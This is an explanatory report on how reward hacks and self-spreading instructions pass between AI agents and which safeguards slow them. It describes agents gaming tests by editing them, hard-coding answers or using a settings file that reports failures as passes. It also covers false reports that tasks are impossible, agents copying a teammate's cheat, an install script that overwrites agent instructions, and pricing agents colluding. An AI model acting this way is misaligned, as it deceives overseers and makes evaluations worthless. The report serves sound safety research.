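The most complete protection in any of these studies came from a one-paragraph warning tested in *Mind Viruses*. Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents that some ideas promote their own spread, and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. The ideas planted in this test called for an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or running an unknown script. None of them spread among agents that had read the warning, and some of these agents persuaded the agent carrying the idea to delete it from its own instructions.

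Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning. For 15 generations, a language model rewrote the planted messages after reading how earlier versions had failed. It tried more than 150 versions, and none spread beyond the first agent that received it. They ran this test on only one target model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They conclude that self-propagating ideas are a real but currently limited risk.

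The Cooperative AI Foundation says the study found the risk easy to mitigate, but suggests that the result may instead show how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. Ideas that arise among working agents could be very different from those a language model writes for an experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They created all their ideas with one family of methods, and most of their agents started with little context and little to do. Agents with tasks were less likely to pass an idea on, often because the work distracted them.

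Another reason to doubt that this immunity would extend to reward hacking is that the paragraph taught agents to recognise explicit instructions to pass an idea on. The planted ideas needed such instructions to spread well, but a hack in a shared file contains no request. The subliminal influence that Weckbecker and colleagues studied doesn't depend on a visible request either, and the Foundation expects it to be much harder to filter.

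### Hidden tests

An agent can't tailor its program to a test it can't read. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests on their larger software tasks, successful cheating fell almost to zero. But performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks also fell, presumably because tests help honest agents understand what a program should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance. It reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. Agents could still write special code for the tests they could see.

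Vaid proposes marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If those tests were sound, this would reverse the labels in Vaid's task, with correct programs marked accepted and cheats marked rejected, so agents would see honest work succeed. Vaid hasn't tested this, and agents could still see rejected cheats in the file.

Hidden tests don't stop hacks that attack the testing software. For example, a settings file that reports every failure as a pass works whatever the tests contain. The stricter grader that Hu and colleagues used to confirm hacks shows how to block this kind of attack. It ran each program separately from the testing software, ignored the settings file, counted an early exit as a failure, and compared answers as text, so an object built to equal any expected answer gave no advantage. But some models still got past this grader by hard-coding the expected answers,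 which hidden tests would have prevented, so a good evaluator needs both protections.

### A way to report an impossible task

Agents cheat less if they can say that a task is broken. On the larger software tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents stop work and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

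Clear instructions also reduced cheating, but the effect varied by model and task. On the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

These results come from agents working alone. Every agent in Vaid's study also had a strict rule and a way to give up, but most still cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. The studies used different models, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that seeing a teammate cheat successfully can override both safeguards.

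Agents could also game the system by falsely reporting that tasks are impossible. If developers reward a report as highly as a finished task, an agent can earn the full reward by calling every hard task impossible. If they give no reward for reports, an honest agent scores worse than one that cheats without getting caught. Developers therefore have to check at least some of the reports and reward the correct ones.

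### Repairing the measure

Repairing a faulty evaluator removes the reason to copy a hack, and many evaluators need it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that frontier models could hack 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. They propose an automated "hacker–fixer loop" that makes evaluators harder to exploit without people having to patch each task by hand.

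Thaman tested repairs that included checking each step, randomly varying intermediate results, protecting the grading files and limiting what agents could read. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Protecting the grading process had the largest effect of any single change, reducing exploits by 41.5%. The unprotected version imitated common practice, so many evaluators could probably reduce exploits a lot by making similar changes.

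Thaman didn't test copying. If repairs cut copying in the same proportion and left honest success unchanged, a propagation factor of 3.40 would fall to about 0.4. But Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits and harder tasks require more complicated evaluators.

Repairs are less complete when another model judges the quality of an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judge models used to train a model on medical and science questions. One judge agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the other 92%. With the weaker judge, the trained model's scores rose sharply, while the panel's ratings improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it.

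### What carries over to open markets

In all these experiments, somebody controlled the shared file, the tests or the agents' instructions. In an open market, agents from many companies can read the same public code and compete for the same customers, and nobody controls the whole record. Most of what slowed or stopped the spread in the experiments has a counterpart in an open market, but usually a weaker one.

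| Brake | Nearest counterpart in an open market | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a hack from view | A code-sharing site takes it down | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Warnings | Security bulletins and customer reviews | Rivals can post false ones |
| Review | Each buyer checks what it buys | Every buyer pays for its own checks |
| Models that refuse | Developers build refusal into models sold to many companies | Customers can choose a model that refuses less |
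| Hidden tests | Each buyer keeps its own | Small buyers may not have any |
| Reporting a broken task | An agent tells its client | The client may prefer a passing result |
| Repairing the measure | The owner of a benchmark or rating system fixes it | Some measures have no owner |

Some natural limits on spread may be stronger on open platforms. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook and found about 2,000 meant to spread an idea from agent to agent, but no clear case of success. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts that seemed to belong to one person wrote most of the posts, and activity soon died out when they stopped posting. A mock religion did slightly better, but one agent wrote most of its posts.

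The methods that had produced contagious messages for pairs of agents also failed on a simulated social network. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea being spread. The only method that worked moderately well was an installation script that overwrote the instructions of any agent that ran it. A reward hack inside a popular software package could similarly reach many agents without persuading them.

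The Moltbook result is only weakly reassuring about reward hacking, because agents there gained little by repeating someone else's slogan, but a hack that passes a widely used test benefits every agent that adopts it. The test's owner can fix it and usually has a reason to, since a test that everyone games loses its value. Nobody owns profit as a measure, so when pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, courts and regulators have to correct the problem, which takes much longer.
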